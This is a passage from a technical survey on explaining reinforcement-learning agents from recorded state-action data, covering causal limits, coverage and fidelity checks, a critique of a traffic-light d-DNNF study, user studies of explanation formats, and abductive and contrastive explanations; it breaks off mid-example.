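Their sixth case is also a partial exception. An agent had to reach a reward behind a door, sometimes needing a key to open it, and the door started open or closed at random. Because the door's state was randomised, as in an experiment, a record of ordinary runs could show whether it affects how often the agent picks up the key. The same record could mislead about whether the key affects the reward. When one agent skipped the key by choice, it got the reward 98.9% of the time, probably because it skipped the key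 mainly when the door was already open. When the researchers stopped it from taking the key, the figure fell to 49.7%.

In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) explain when passive data can support causal conclusions. One condition is that no unrecorded factor (an unmeasured confounder) influences both the action and the outcome. A common method also requires overlap, meaning every action has some chance of occurring in every situation. They show that without assumptions like these, watching an agent may not be enough to support claims about its policy or performance.

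A deterministic policy never meets the overlap condition, because it takes only one action in each state. So even a complete record of the crossing couldn't show whether pedestrians would wait less if the controller let them walk in state 110.

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, are more optimistic and estimate causal effects from recorded play. They assume that their chosen features include every relevant variable, and they add elapsed time so that events common at the same stage of a game don't look causally linked. Their models predicted agents' actions with 86% to 91% accuracy in four environments, although an ordinary decision tree did better in the simplest one (94% against 91%).

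This accuracy is weak evidence that the causal links are right. In the T-shaped maze, the rule "agent A goes to the pill" predicts about 99% of agent A's recorded choices but is still false. Zhang and colleagues describe their models as stand-ins for the policy's behaviour over the collected runs. They simulated one change suggested by a causal link, and the game developed as predicted. Further tests of that kind would be more convincing than higher accuracy.

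### What access to the agent would add

With a simulator, an analyst can put the agent in a chosen state and see what it does. Two trials would fill the crossing's missing rows if the controller is deterministic and has no memory. To find which facts matter in a state with 30 variables, the analyst can change one variable at a time, which takes 30 more trials. This can still miss pairs of facts that matter only in combination.

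The simulator that Déletang and colleagues describe can also rewind a run, restore the agent's memory and change the random seed. Investigators can use these controls to distinguish hidden memory from real randomness. If the same observation leads to different actions after different histories, but always to the same action whenever the same memory is restored, the agent is relying on its memory.

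The new state-action pairs can go into the same formula as the old ones, but they should have weight 0 in questions about frequency because the analyst chose how often they occur. Otherwise, a thousand trials at an empty crossing would make it seem that the road is normally empty.

Later work extends the use of experiments. Verma and Srivastava (2021), in *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, show that having an agent run instructions in a simulator is enough to derive a causal model efficiently, if the setting is deterministic, fully observable and unchanging. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) randomly disturbs an agent's actions and measures the effect on its reward. This addresses the consequences of actions, which a list of pairs leaves out.

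*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, November 2026) applies the same reasoning to supervising AI agents. It uses randomised checks during an agent's work to estimate when stepping in would improve the final result, and it can compare many rules for intervening using a relatively small set of such runs.

Experiments have drawbacks too. Déletang and colleagues call their approach labour-intensive, since a person has to think of each hypothesis and design a test for it. They also don't report any measure of uncertainty for their estimates. If a simulator differs from the real road, experiments in it can produce precise estimates for the wrong environment.

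### What to check before trusting an answer

The checks below are suggestions that follow from the problems above, and no published tool is known to include them all.

Each percentage should come with the counts behind it. "People walk in 100% of cases when no car is waiting" is much less impressive once we know that it rests on 2 of 2 recorded states and 20 visits, and that 2 other possible states were never seen. When there are too many possible states to list, we can use the standard Good–Turing estimate, which takes the share of observations whose state occurs only once as the chance that the next observation will show a new state. If 4,000 of 10,000 observations have a state that occurs only once, that chance is roughly 40%.

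This estimate treats observations as independent, but an agent's observations are not. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* points out that an agent's actions affect what it observes next. Two observations seconds apart may be nearly identical, so a random split of the record would make coverage look better than it is. It is safer to set aside whole runs, preferably from different days or traffic conditions, and check how many of their states appear in the rest of the record.

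The runs set aside can also test fidelity, or how well the formula matches the agent. The observed-only formula contains every recorded pair by construction, so testing it on the record that produced it is pointless. The useful figure is how often the agent repeats its recorded action when it returns to a recorded state in new runs. Frequent mismatches suggest randomness, memory, a missing variable or a change in the policy.

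A fidelity score also needs a clear definition because, according to the same paper, similar-looking measures can contradict one another. The rule "cars always go" matches the crossing's controller in 75% of visits but only 50% of states, and no pedestrian could ever cross under it.

Good coverage and fidelity are not enough to show that the agent acts *because* of some fact. That claim also requires at least one pair of states that differ only in that fact and have different actions, and a reason to believe that nothing relevant is missing from the record. If the decision at stake is important, someone should change the fact and watch what the agent does.

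## What did the traffic-light study find?

Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues tried the method on a simulated traffic light, in what appears to be its only experiment with publicly available results. They trained several controllers, recorded what each one did, compiled the records and published the answers to four queries. All four answers matched what they expected of a sensible traffic light, but at least one set of percentages would have been the same for a badly faulty one.

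### The junction and its controllers

The junction joins four roads in SUMO, a traffic simulator. Each road is 750 metres long and has four incoming lanes, with the left-most lane reserved for left turns. Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues treat that lane as one "movement" and the other three lanes as another, which gives eight movements across the four roads. They divide each movement into ten cells, which are shorter near the junction. One variable per cell represents whether it contains a vehicle, so the junction has 80 variables.

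The controller chooses among four light phases:

- **NS:** north-south traffic going straight on
- **NSL:** north-south traffic turning left
- **EW:** east-west traffic going straight on
- **EWL:** east-west traffic turning left

It learned to choose by deep Q-learning. A Q-value estimates how much reward will eventually follow from taking action a in state s. After each action, the program compares the estimate with what happened and adjusts it:

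Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of each adjustment, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The junction has too many states for a table of Q-values, so a neural network with five hidden layers of 400 units estimates them.

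The reward is the fall in total waiting time since the previous decision. The study's formula adds up the waiting time of every car that has arrived so far. That total can never fall, so the reward could never be positive. The researchers reused an existing simulation, whose documentation probably explains the discrepancy. Vidali writes in *Deep Q-Learning Agent for Traffic Signal Control* that a car's waiting time stops counting once it has crossed the junction, so the controller earns a reward by letting through cars that have waited a long time.

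Training lasted 100 episodes of 5,400 seconds (90 minutes) each. The share of random actions fell steadily from 99% in the first episode to zero in the last. A trained controller that always picks the phase with the highest Q-value is deterministic, as the method requires.

The controllers differed only in how far from the junction they could observe. Agent 1 observed the cell nearest the junction in each movement, Agent 2 the nearest two, and so on up to Agent 10. Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues write that they trained seven controllers, but also that they recorded agents 1 to 10. Their training chart shows seven agents (1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10).

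Agents 2 and 3 performed worse than Agent 1, although they saw everything it saw and more. The researchers suggest that these two agents could not tell a queue from a passing car, and that agents like Agent 10 could do so more easily because they saw further up the road. The result could also be due to chance, since the researchers don't mention repeating the training. Repeats would not have taken long, as Vidali reports that 100 episodes took about 45 minutes on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card.

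### How much of the junction did the records cover?

The researchers then ran each trained controller through 100 simulations to create its record. They don't report how many decisions each record contains. If these simulations were as long as the training episodes, each could fit at most 540 ten-second phases, or about 385 if the controller changed phase every time and added four seconds of yellow. A record would then contain between about 38,600 and 54,000 decisions.

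The table below compares the upper figure with the number of possible states. The coverage column shows the maximum possible coverage, reached only if no state occurred twice. The distances are based on an assumed length of 7 metres for each of the four nearest cells, which makes the ten cells total exactly 750 metres.

| Agent | Distance seen | Variables | Possible states | Highest possible coverage |
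|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 m | 8 | 256 | all of them |
| 2 | 14 m | 16 | 65,536 | 82% |
| 3 | 21 m | 24 | 17 million | 0.3% |
| 5 | 40 m | 40 | 1.1 trillion | 1 in 20 million |
| 7 | 100 m | 56 | 72 quadrillion | 1 in 1.3 trillion |
| 9 | 400 m | 72 | 4.7 × 10²¹ | 1 in 87 quadrillion |
| 10 | 750 m | 80 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1 in 22 quintillion |

Many of these states would almost never occur on a real road, so Agent 7's record probably covers far more of the traffic it normally encounters than it appears to from the table. Even so, the published answers draw on very different records. Agent 1 has so few states that its record could be nearly complete, while Agent 7's is a tiny sample of its possible states.

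### The published answers

Three of the four queries ask how likely each phase is:

| Condition | Agent | NS | NSL | EW | EWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in the first east straight-on cell; first east left-turn cell unknown; all other cells empty | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| None | 7 | 33.6% | 13.7% | 37.3% | 15.4% |
| Vehicle in the first east straight-on cell; everything else unknown | 7 | 21.4% | 11.7% | 58.2% | 8.0% |

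The fourth query reverses the direction and asks what the junction looks like when Agent 1 chooses NS.

For the first row, where a car is waiting in the east, Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues describe a 50% chance of either east-west phase (EW or EWL). This probably reflects the one variable the query leaves open, rather than a random choice by the controller. Agent 1 has eight variables and the query fixes seven, which leaves two states, one with a car waiting to turn left and one without. A deterministic controller takes one action in each state, so it probably chooses EW in one and EWL in the other.

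We would expect EWL when a car is waiting to turn left and EW when none is. A controller that did the opposite would give a green light to an empty left-turn lane while a car waited to go straight on, but its percentages would also be 50/50. Fixing the last variable would distinguish the two controllers, because each answer would then be 100% for one phase. The researchers show the compiled graph for this query, which should have a branch for each case, but discuss only the percentages.

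The second row, which sets no condition, suggests that the researchers used the observed-only encoding. Its published figures range from 13.7% to 37.3%. The open encoding, which allows any action in unseen states, would give each phase 25%, correct to at least nine decimal places, because Agent 7's recorded states would be far outnumbered by 72 quadrillion others.

The study's small car-starting example suggests the same thing. Its data has three rows: insert the key if it isn't in the car, switch to drive mode if the key is in but drive mode is off, and drive if the key is in and drive mode is on. The data doesn't include the fourth state, with drive mode on and no key, and the compiled graph has no model for it either. Neither clue is conclusive for the traffic light, since a formula built from shortened rows could also give uneven percentages.

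The researchers interpret the second row as time. They say straight-on phases got more time than left-turn phases because more traffic was going straight on. The two straight-on phases account for 70.9% of the recorded states, and the two left-turn phases for 29.1%. These figures are close to shares of green time only if few states repeated.

Quiet periods are the main reason for doubt, because the percentages probably give too much weight to busy moments. When no car is within 100 metres, Agent 7 is always in the same state and always chooses the same phase, so an hour without cars would add only one model to the formula. Some quiet periods are likely, since arrivals in Vidali's default settings rise until the middle of an episode and then slowly decline, although Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues used their own mix of heavy and light traffic. The same reading would be much less accurate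 for Agent 1, whose tens of thousands of decisions fall on at most 256 states.

The study's explanation of the pattern is plausible, but the figures don't test it. In Vidali's default settings, 75% of cars go straight on and 25% turn left or right, and cars turning right use the straight-on phases. If turns split evenly between left and right, only 12.5% of cars need a left-turn phase, less than half the 29.1% share those phases have in the table. The study may have used a different split. Retraining the controller with more left-turning traffic would test the explanation directly, by showing whether the left-turn phases' share rises.

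The researchers also don't mention that, in the second row, EW is about 11% more common than NS, and EWL is about 12% more common than NSL. Vidali's default traffic is the same on all four roads, so it wouldn't explain these differences. Someone debugging the controller would want to know whether they came from the traffic in the study, chance in training, or the selection of states in the record.

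In the third row, where everything else is unknown, a vehicle in the first straight-on cell from the east raises the likelihood of EW from 37.3% to 58.2%. Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues call this the marginal gain from the vehicle's presence, and it is in the direction they expected. The row's four figures add up to only 99.3%. Rounding to one decimal place can explain a gap of at most 0.2 points, so there is probably a misprint.

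Comparing this row with the second understates the difference, because the second row includes the states with a car in that cell. It would be better to compare it with the states where the cell is empty, but the study gives no figure for those. If the cell were occupied in half of the recorded states, the likelihood of EW without a car there would be (37.3 − 0.5 × 58.2)/0.5 = 16.4%, and the difference would be about 42 points instead of 21.

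Even that difference might be due to other cars, since a car at the stop line often has a queue behind it that Agent 7 also observes. The researchers had the trained network, so they could have changed only the input for the car at the stop line in each recorded state and counted how often the chosen phase changed, without running the simulator.

When Agent 1 chooses NS, vehicles are very likely to be in the north and south straight-on movements and less likely to be in the others. A screenshot of the researchers' interactive tool shows these likelihoods.

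This answer is easier to interpret than those for Agent 7. If the record contains all 256 states, each cell is occupied in exactly half of them, whatever the traffic was like, so a cell occupied in much more than 50% of the NS states must be linked to the controller's rule. Agent 7 has no such fixed baseline. One of its cells is 40 metres long and will often contain a car, so a high percentage for that cell could reflect only the traffic. To distinguish the two, the software would need to show the cell's likelihood under all phases next to its likelihood under NS.

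### How strong is the evidence?

The study shows that the whole process can run on a trained neural-network controller and give reasonable answers both from states to actions and from actions to states. That is useful for a first demonstration, but Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues go further and recommend the tool for debugging, on the grounds that every answer matched their intuition.

Agreement with intuition is weak support, because a debugging tool is most valuable when the answer is a surprise. A stronger test would be to plant a fault, for example by disconnecting one sensor during training, and ask people who don't know about it to find the problem using the tool. The researchers could also have investigated the poor performance of Agents 2 and 3, but the study reports no queries to either agent. If their explanation for it is right, these agents often give a green light to passing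 cars while longer queues wait elsewhere. The agents' records alone can't show this, since neither agent sees beyond about 21 metres. But the simulator could have logged all 80 cells alongside each decision, and the same queries could then have tested the explanation.

The study also has no fidelity test. A complete test of Agent 1 would have been simple, requiring only feeding all 256 states to the network and comparing its choices with the record. It would also have shown which states never came up in the simulations. Testing Agent 7 would have required fresh runs, and with so many possible states, much of the new traffic might not match any recorded state. The share that did match would be worth measuring, because the observed-only formula has no answer for the rest.

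The most important missing comparison is with a plain table. Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues reject a large table of states and actions because the number of possible states grows exponentially, but a table of the record needs rows only for the states that occurred, at most 256 for Agent 1 and about 54,000 for Agent 7. If the observed-only reading is right, filtering those rows in a spreadsheet would give every percentage in the study.

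The same lists, written as uncompressed d-DNNFs, would have at most 3,328 and about 3.3 million edges. The compiled graphs may be far smaller, but without published sizes or timings, the experiment doesn't show whether compilation was worthwhile here.

They distinguish their approach from SHAP, which most earlier attempts to explain traffic models had used. SHAP scores how much each input contributed to a particular output. In their view, it identifies individual factors, while their approach builds a hierarchy of insights. They did not run the two on the same controller, so it isn't clear which an engineer would have learned more from.

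Another option was to avoid using a black box. *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy* (2019) argues that transport agencies, which face legal liability and regulation, will most likely not adopt signal controllers that people can't interpret. It also criticises methods that train a deep network and then derive an interpretable controller from it, because the system remains opaque while it learns. The same objection applies to compiling a record after training, at least for a controller that keeps learning on a real road. The 2020 controller learned entirely in simulation, so its mistakes during training didn't delay real traffic.

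### Has anyone used the method since?

No one seems to have published a replication of the traffic-light study or applied its method to another agent. The suggestion that the method would work on human decisions also seems untested.

The closest later work, *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (2025), applies the same compilation technique to a formula whose models are the plans that solve a task within a chosen number of steps. The formula comes from a description of the task, so its counts cover the plans an agent could follow and provide no evidence of what any agent did.

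*Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) takes a different approach to explaining opaque agents. It builds a probabilistic model of an agent's behaviour and uses it to quantify the agent's intentions at any moment. The model can answer questions such as "what do you want to do now?", where the answer might be "deliver soup", and "how do you plan to do it?". A record of unordered pairs cannot answer the second kind of question. The paper also proposes measures of how interpretable and how reliable its explanations are, which the traffic-light study did not attempt to assess.

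## What does the user see, and can people understand it?

Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues built an interactive tool for their traffic light. Switches on the left of the screen let the user turn individual state variables and actions on or off, and the compiled graph appears beside them. The tool then conditions the formula on these choices and displays the graph without the branches that no longer apply. Another display shows likelihoods, such as how often each stretch of road contains a vehicle when the controller chooses the north-south phase.

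Each switch also needs an unset position, because one of the published queries leaves a cell unknown while fixing all the others. Users need to distinguish "off" from "unset". At the crossing, with the pedestrian switch on, people walk in 75% of the recorded states when the car switch is unset and in 100% when it is off.

In the study's small car-starting example, the top OR of the full graph splits on whether drive mode is on. Where it is off, a lower OR splits on whether the key is in the car. Switching on "key inside car" removes the branch of the lower OR in which the agent inserts the key. In the remaining graph, the agent drives if drive mode is on and switches to drive mode if it is off. Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues advise reading such a graph from top to bottom and looking at the left-most item under each OR, which is where the branches contradict each other.

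Most people would find the labels hard to understand. "E-G0_0-7" stands for the first seven metres of the straight-on lanes from the east. An engineer could learn this code, but "car at the east stop line" would be easier for everyone and wouldn't affect the computation.

### A session at the crossing

Suppose an engineer wanted the crossing's controller to let people walk whenever a pedestrian is waiting, and loads the record into a tool like this one. The tool uses the observed-only encoding, and the engineer makes three queries in a row:

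| Switches set | Recorded states left | Cars go | People walk | Car waiting | Raining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on | 4 | 25% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Pedestrian on, cars go on | 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Pedestrian on, car on | 2 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The first answer surprises the engineer, who expected cars to go in 0% of these states. The second query isolates the exception, a single state with a car waiting in dry weather. The waiting car seems the obvious cause, so the engineer unsets the action and sets the car to waiting instead. If a waiting car fully explained the action, cars would now go in 100% of states. They go in only 50%, so something else must matter.

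The graph now shows the rest clearly in two branches, one where it is raining and people walk, and one where it is dry and cars go.

The engineer never asked for a rule about rain, so they need to find out where it came from. The controller may have learned it in training, or the rain may coincide with something the record leaves out. In the 100 observations described earlier, the dry state had 25 visits and the wet one had only 5. If all 5 came from the same afternoon, the engineer should check what else was different that day. To test directly whether rain changes the controller's action, the engineer can give it two states that differ only in the rain input.

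People also seem to value follow-up questions when an agent surprises them. In *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), 10 participants read explanations of an agent's actions and could then ask a language model about them. Across 40 responses, they found the conversation helpful when the agent had done something unexpected, but not when it had acted as they expected.

### How well do people read logical explanations?

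Booth and colleagues tested the form of the explanation rather than a tool. Researchers in several fields had assumed that DNF is the natural form for people to read, and Hayes and Shah's robots used it to describe their own behaviour. Booth and colleagues expected people to be most accurate, fastest and most confident with DNF.

The researchers built agents for three domains: driving on a highway, sorting casualties by urgency in an emergency, and playing chopsticks, a hand game that involves adding up fingers. They simulated each agent, recorded what it did and summarised the conditions for each action as a DNF formula. They then translated these formulas into other forms, using DSHARP for the d-DNNF versions.

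Participants saw eight forms. Five were DNF, CNF, d-DNNF, OBDD and a version of DNF whose branches exclude one another. The other three were "inverted" versions of the DNF, CNF and d-DNNF formulas, which apply negation to whole groups of facts. For example, "not A and not B" becomes "none of: A, B".

Every explanation appeared as an indented list in English, with phrases like "all of" and "one or more of" in place of logical symbols. The participant looked at a situation, read the explanation and decided whether the agent would take the action.

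Some of the agents were deliberately bad. A sensible driver might merge left when the left lane is clear and there is a vehicle in front. The bad driver merged left when there was a vehicle to its left and its exit wasn't next, or when there was no vehicle in front. Participants therefore couldn't rely on their own sense of how to drive and had to work through the text.

The 25 participants came from MIT and each answered 60 questions in about an hour. They were 28 years old on average and rated their familiarity with logic at 3.6 out of 5. Their average accuracy was 92.6%, compared with roughly 50% for guessing. They took 32.5 seconds per question on average and rated their confidence at 4.56 out of 5.

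The researchers tested each factor's effect by comparing statistical models fitted with and without it. A larger χ² in the table below means including the factor improved the fit more. The "decisive" property means that every OR is an if-then-else choice on one variable, as in an OBDD.

| Factor | Accuracy | Time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | χ² = 21.1, p < 0.001 | χ² = 74.5, p < 0.001 | χ² = 124.1, p < 0.001 |
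| Formula size | p = 0.946 | χ² = 66.0, p < 0.001 | χ² = 15.8, p < 0.001 |
| Inverted negation | χ² = 3.98, p = 0.046 | p = 0.806 | p = 0.532 |
| Decisive | p = 0.347 | χ² = 5.02, p = 0.025 | p = 0.404 |
| Decomposable | p = 0.996 | p = 0.176 | χ² = 4.24, p = 0.040 |
| Deterministic | p = 0.502 | p = 0.698 | p = 0.513 |
| OR of ANDs (as in DNF) | p = 0.594 | p = 0.739 | p = 0.472 |
| AND of ORs (as in CNF) | p = 0.836 | p = 0.695 | p = 0.424 |

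DNF had no significant advantage on any measure. The domain mattered far more than the logical form, and 17 of the 25 participants named chopsticks as the hardest domain. Decisive formulas took longer to read, and decomposable ones made people more confident but not more accurate. Determinism, which is essential for counting, had no detectable effect on readers.

The effects of logical form are weak evidence. The table has 18 tests of logical properties, and at a 5% threshold we would expect about one to come out significant by chance. Three did, with p-values between 0.025 and 0.046. The effects of domain and formula size are much more secure. (The paper lists eight degrees of freedom for formula size, although its p-values fit one, but the effects on time and confidence are significant either way.)

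The participants' comments support the finding about negation. Of the 25 participants, 23 called "none of" particularly challenging, and only one mentioned "not both of". Booth and colleagues had predicted that "none of" would cause no trouble, since English has the word "nor", and that "not both of" would be harder. An interface should therefore write "no car and no pedestrian" rather than "none of: car, pedestrian".

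Most participants picked DNF or CNF as the easiest form when they saw examples side by side. They said a d-DNNF formula with four levels of nesting might be "tedious but easy to follow". Some noticed that it could save effort, because a reader who has settled one choice can skip the other branch.

The main study left out two further forms, smooth d-DNNF and a full list of models, because pilot participants were unwilling to engage with the long formulas they produced. These forms are the closest to what the explanation tool works with, since the record is a list of models and standard counting needs a smooth graph. The tool can avoid the problem if it counts on a hidden, smoothed copy and shows users the shorter version.

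### What the accuracy figure covers

The 92.6% accuracy is for small text formulas, each describing when an agent takes a single action. The interactive tool shows a graph covering every action at once, along with percentages, and Booth and colleagues tested neither. The participants came from one university and had some experience with logic. Accuracy was also so high that one form had little room to score higher than another, so the study can't establish that all the forms are equally readable.

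The task was also fairly easy because each question concerned one situation, whereas someone approving a controller has to know whether its rules are safe in every situation. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people a task closer to that of an approver. Participants read a set of constraints in signal temporal logic, which can describe how conditions change over time, and judged whether the constraints would keep an agent out of harm and let it finish its task in a capture-the-flag game.

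Average accuracy was only 45%. Participants tended to approve what they read, so they did better on valid sets of constraints and worse on invalid ones. That tendency is a serious problem if the reader's job is to find faults. The two studies used different logics as well as different tasks, so we can't attribute the whole gap between their results to judging all situations rather than one.

A d-DNNF tool can do this part of the work, because its yes-or-no checks cover every recorded state and it can show a state that breaks a rule. The person then reads a single case, which is the kind of task that Booth and colleagues' participants did well.

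### Do interactive queries help people find faults?

Nobody appears to have published a user study of the d-DNNF tool. The closest substitute is a test of a different query system, *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025). Its users choose conditions from drop-down menus and get back matching video clips of the agent. The researchers first let people type questions freely, but requests like "The Frog can hop away from vehicles" were too ambiguous for a formal system.

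Forty people without expert knowledge took part in the first study, which used a simulated highway. After about ten minutes of training, they matched queries to clips and to written descriptions. On four of the six questions, about 90% chose the right answer out of four options. Nearly all the errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from misunderstanding the menus that set conditions on the whole clip. The first is a labelling problem that a d-DNNF tool would also have.

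In the second study, 13 graduate students looked for a planted fault. The agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and then began trying to hit other vehicles. Eight students could make queries, and five watched a fixed selection of clips.

Six of the eight students with queries revised their first hypothesis, compared with one of the five with fixed clips. Four of the eight ended with the exact trigger, as did one of the five. However, four of the five students with fixed clips had included the exact trigger among their first guesses, and most of them later abandoned it because they couldn't find the clips they needed to check it. The groups were too small to compare success rates firmly, but the sessions show in detail how people use queries.

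One student suspected that the trigger was being in lane 2 and above another car. The student queried both conditions together, then "above" without the lane, then lane 2 alone, which the results ruled out as the trigger. The engineer at the crossing also changed one condition at a time to see which ones mattered.

The same student had earlier made a different mistake when revising a query, adding a destination lane to "challenge" the agent and see whether it would fail. The experimenter had to explain that the system only finds clips in which the agent did what the query describes. Switches could easily cause the same confusion. Turning on "pedestrian waiting" looks like putting a pedestrian at the crossing, but it only filters the record. A label such as "show recorded states with a pedestrian" would make this clearer.

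Amitai and colleagues also warn that queries may needlessly burden someone who only wants a general idea of what an agent does. They suggest starting with a fixed summary and then moving on to queries. In a d-DNNF tool, the likelihoods with no switches set could serve as that summary.

### Should users see the graph?

The interface does not have to display the conditioned graph, because a program can answer questions without changing the graph, as Lonca's library decdnnf_rs does.

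The best argument for displaying the graph is an answer like the engineer's third one. "Cars go 50%, people walk 50%" could easily be mistaken for a random choice, but the graph shows that the choice depends on rain. A list of the two matching states would show this equally well. The graph becomes more useful when there are many matching states but few distinct choices. With the ten extra lamps from the compilation example, the third query would match 2,048 states. That list would be too long to read, but a well-compiled graph would still have one small part for the crossing and a separate one for each lamp.

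A tool could also point out the deciding switch without a graph. If it is always raining when people walk and never raining when cars go, rain determines which of them goes. The two-pass count can detect this with one run per action. This feature is a suggestion based on the algorithm, not a description of a published tool.

The evidence on using graphs as displays is mixed. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) compared two summaries of how a team of robots divides its tasks. Twenty participants correctly answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions using a table of assignments and a list of ordering rules, but only 3.1 using a separate graph for each robot. But the graphs didn't show how the robots cooperated, so the difference may be due to content rather than format. Participants rated the two summaries about equally on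 most measures, so users' preferences may not show which display they understand better.

Earlier studies that Booth and colleagues review disagree about the best format. In one, 51 non-experts did better with decision tables than with trees or written rules, while two others found trees easier than rules. Sabbatini (2026), in *A Parametric Model of Cognitive Complexity for Symbolic Knowledge-Based Decision Systems*, offers a possible reason. Some forms can take more effort to read than others that are logically equivalent, depending on the number of rules, the number of conditions in each, and how well the reader copes with each kind of complexity.

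*Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) judges a formula by the size of the explanation for each decision, and requires short explanations for negative decisions as well as positive ones. By that standard, a large graph is acceptable if the user needs to read only a small part of it to understand any one decision. At the crossing, two facts are enough to explain the action in any recorded state.

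A sensible default would show likelihoods with their counts and a short list of examples, and offer the graph once the user's conditions have reduced it to a few branches. It should also mark gaps in the record. In a second study by Boggess and colleagues, 21 participants predicted robots' behaviour more accurately when explanations included conditions that "may" apply, and the extra information didn't slow them down.

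Some users would rather type a question than set switches, and a language model could answer in ordinary sentences. But it might describe what a sensible agent would do instead of what this agent was recorded doing. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models are prone to this, and its prompts instruct the model to explain the agent's policy rather than invent its own rationale. It would be safer to use the language model only to translate the question into switch settings, and to let the user check those settings before reading the answer. A user who asked about rainy days could then easily see if the rain switch was unset.

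## Can the compiled form give reasons as well as percentages?

Percentages describe groups of states, but people often ask about a single decision. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at the crossing in the rain, no car is waiting (state 011), and the controller lets people walk. A bystander might ask why it did that, or why it didn't let cars go. Researchers have defined both questions exactly for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes, and the definitions carry over to an agent if we treat its action as the class.

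An abductive explanation shows why the agent chose an action. It is a set of facts about the state that guarantees the action whatever the other facts are. A contrastive explanation shows why the agent didn't choose something else. It is a set of variables whose change could lead to a different action while the rest of the state stays the same. Neither set can contain redundant members, but it doesn't have to be the smallest possible, so one decision can have several explanations of different lengths.

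Shih, Choi and Darwiche defined abductive explanations for classifiers in 2018, calling them "prime implicant explanations", and *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) still uses their definition. Darwiche and Hirth call these explanations "sufficient reasons" in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020).

### Testing whether some facts are enough

Let E be a set of facts from a recorded state, a the action and Σ the compiled formula. The facts guarantee the action exactly when adding the action as a condition leaves the count unchanged:

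count(Σ | E) = count(Σ | E ∧ a)

If the two counts are equal, every model that fits the facts has action a. A program can also check this without counting, by fixing E and ¬a and testing whether any model is left.

Under the observed-only encoding, where only recorded states count, the facts of state 011 give:

| Facts fixed | Matching states | People walk in | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 3 | no |
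| no car | 2 | 2 | yes |
| pedestrian | 4 | 3 | no |
| rain | 3 | 2 | no |
| no car, pedestrian | 2 | 2 | yes, but "pedestrian" is redundant |
| no car, rain | 1 | 1 | yes, but "rain" is redundant |
| pedestrian, rain | 2 | 2 | yes |

The abductive explanations are therefore {no car} and {pedestrian, rain}.

Rain makes no difference in state 011, since people also walk in 010. Its inclusion in the reason {pedestrian, rain} still shows that it matters somewhere, because a pedestrian alone doesn't guarantee walking in the dry state 110. Darwiche and Hirth use this kind of reasoning to show from an unbiased decision that a classifier is biased. The inference is weaker when the record is incomplete, because it may lack a pair of states that differ only in rain.

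### Finding one explanation by deletion

With n variables there are 2ⁿ sets of facts to test, but a program can find one abductive explanation with only n tests:

1. Start with every fact about the state.
2. Go through the facts one at a time. Remove a fact if the remaining ones still guarantee the action, and otherwise keep it.
3. Return the facts that are left.

For state 011, suppose the program tries removing the facts about the car, the pedestrian and the rain, in that order. It removes "no car" because the other two facts are enough to guarantee the action. It keeps "pedestrian" because people walk in only two of the three rainy states, and it keeps "rain" because they walk in only three of the four states with a pedestrian. This leaves {pedestrian, rain}, while the reverse order leaves {no car}. One pass is enough because a set of facts that doesn't guarantee the action still won't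 guarantee it after more facts are removed.

The order gives designers some control. If the program tries to remove obscure sensor readings first, the explanation will favour facts that users understand.

The procedure for a contrastive explanation starts with every variable free to change, then fixes each one at its actual value if another action would still be possible. In state 011, fixing "no car" would rule out cars going, so c stays free. Fixing "pedestrian" still allows state 110, where cars go, so the procedure fixes p. Also fixing "rain" would leave only states where people walk, so r stays free. The result is {c, r}, meaning that cars would go if a car were waiting and it were not raining.

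With yes-or-no variables, each contrastive explanation points to one state, which we reach by flipping exactly the variables it names. This suggests a shortcut for a plain list of rows, derived here from the definitions. The program compares 011 with every recorded state where cars go and notes which variables differ:

- 100 differs in {c, p, r}
- 101 differs in {c, p}
- 110 differs in {c, r}

Discarding {c, p, r}, which contains the other two sets, leaves every contrastive explanation. If an agent has many actions, the same comparison can answer a narrower question, such as why a traffic light did not choose the east-west phase.

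If the record shows two different actions for the same state, neither action has an abductive explanation, because even the full list of facts doesn't guarantee either one. The program should check that the full state guarantees the action before it starts deleting facts.

### How the two kinds of explanation fit together

A hitting set of several sets contains at least one member of each, and it is minimal if every member is needed. The contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the abductive explanations, and vice versa. In state 011, the variables in the abductive explanations are {c} and {p, r}. To hit both, we need c and either p or r, so the contrastive explanations are {c, p} and {c, r}. To hit both of those, we need either c alone or p and r together, which gives back {c} and {p, r}.

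Each abductive explanation guarantees the action, so a change can alter the action only if it includes a variable from every one of them. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a university applicant whose rejection had two such explanations. One was a failed essay and a failed interview, and the other was a low SAT score, medium grades and the failed interview. Since both include the interview, passing it could have been enough to avoid rejection.

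Huang, Izza and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Explanations for Knowledge Compilation Languages*, use this relationship to list every explanation of a decision. A SAT solver, which searches for a model of a formula, proposes a set of variables to fix. If those facts are enough, the program shrinks them to an abductive explanation. If not, the variables left out must contain a contrastive one. Each result then rules out some future proposals. For state 011, a run could go like this:

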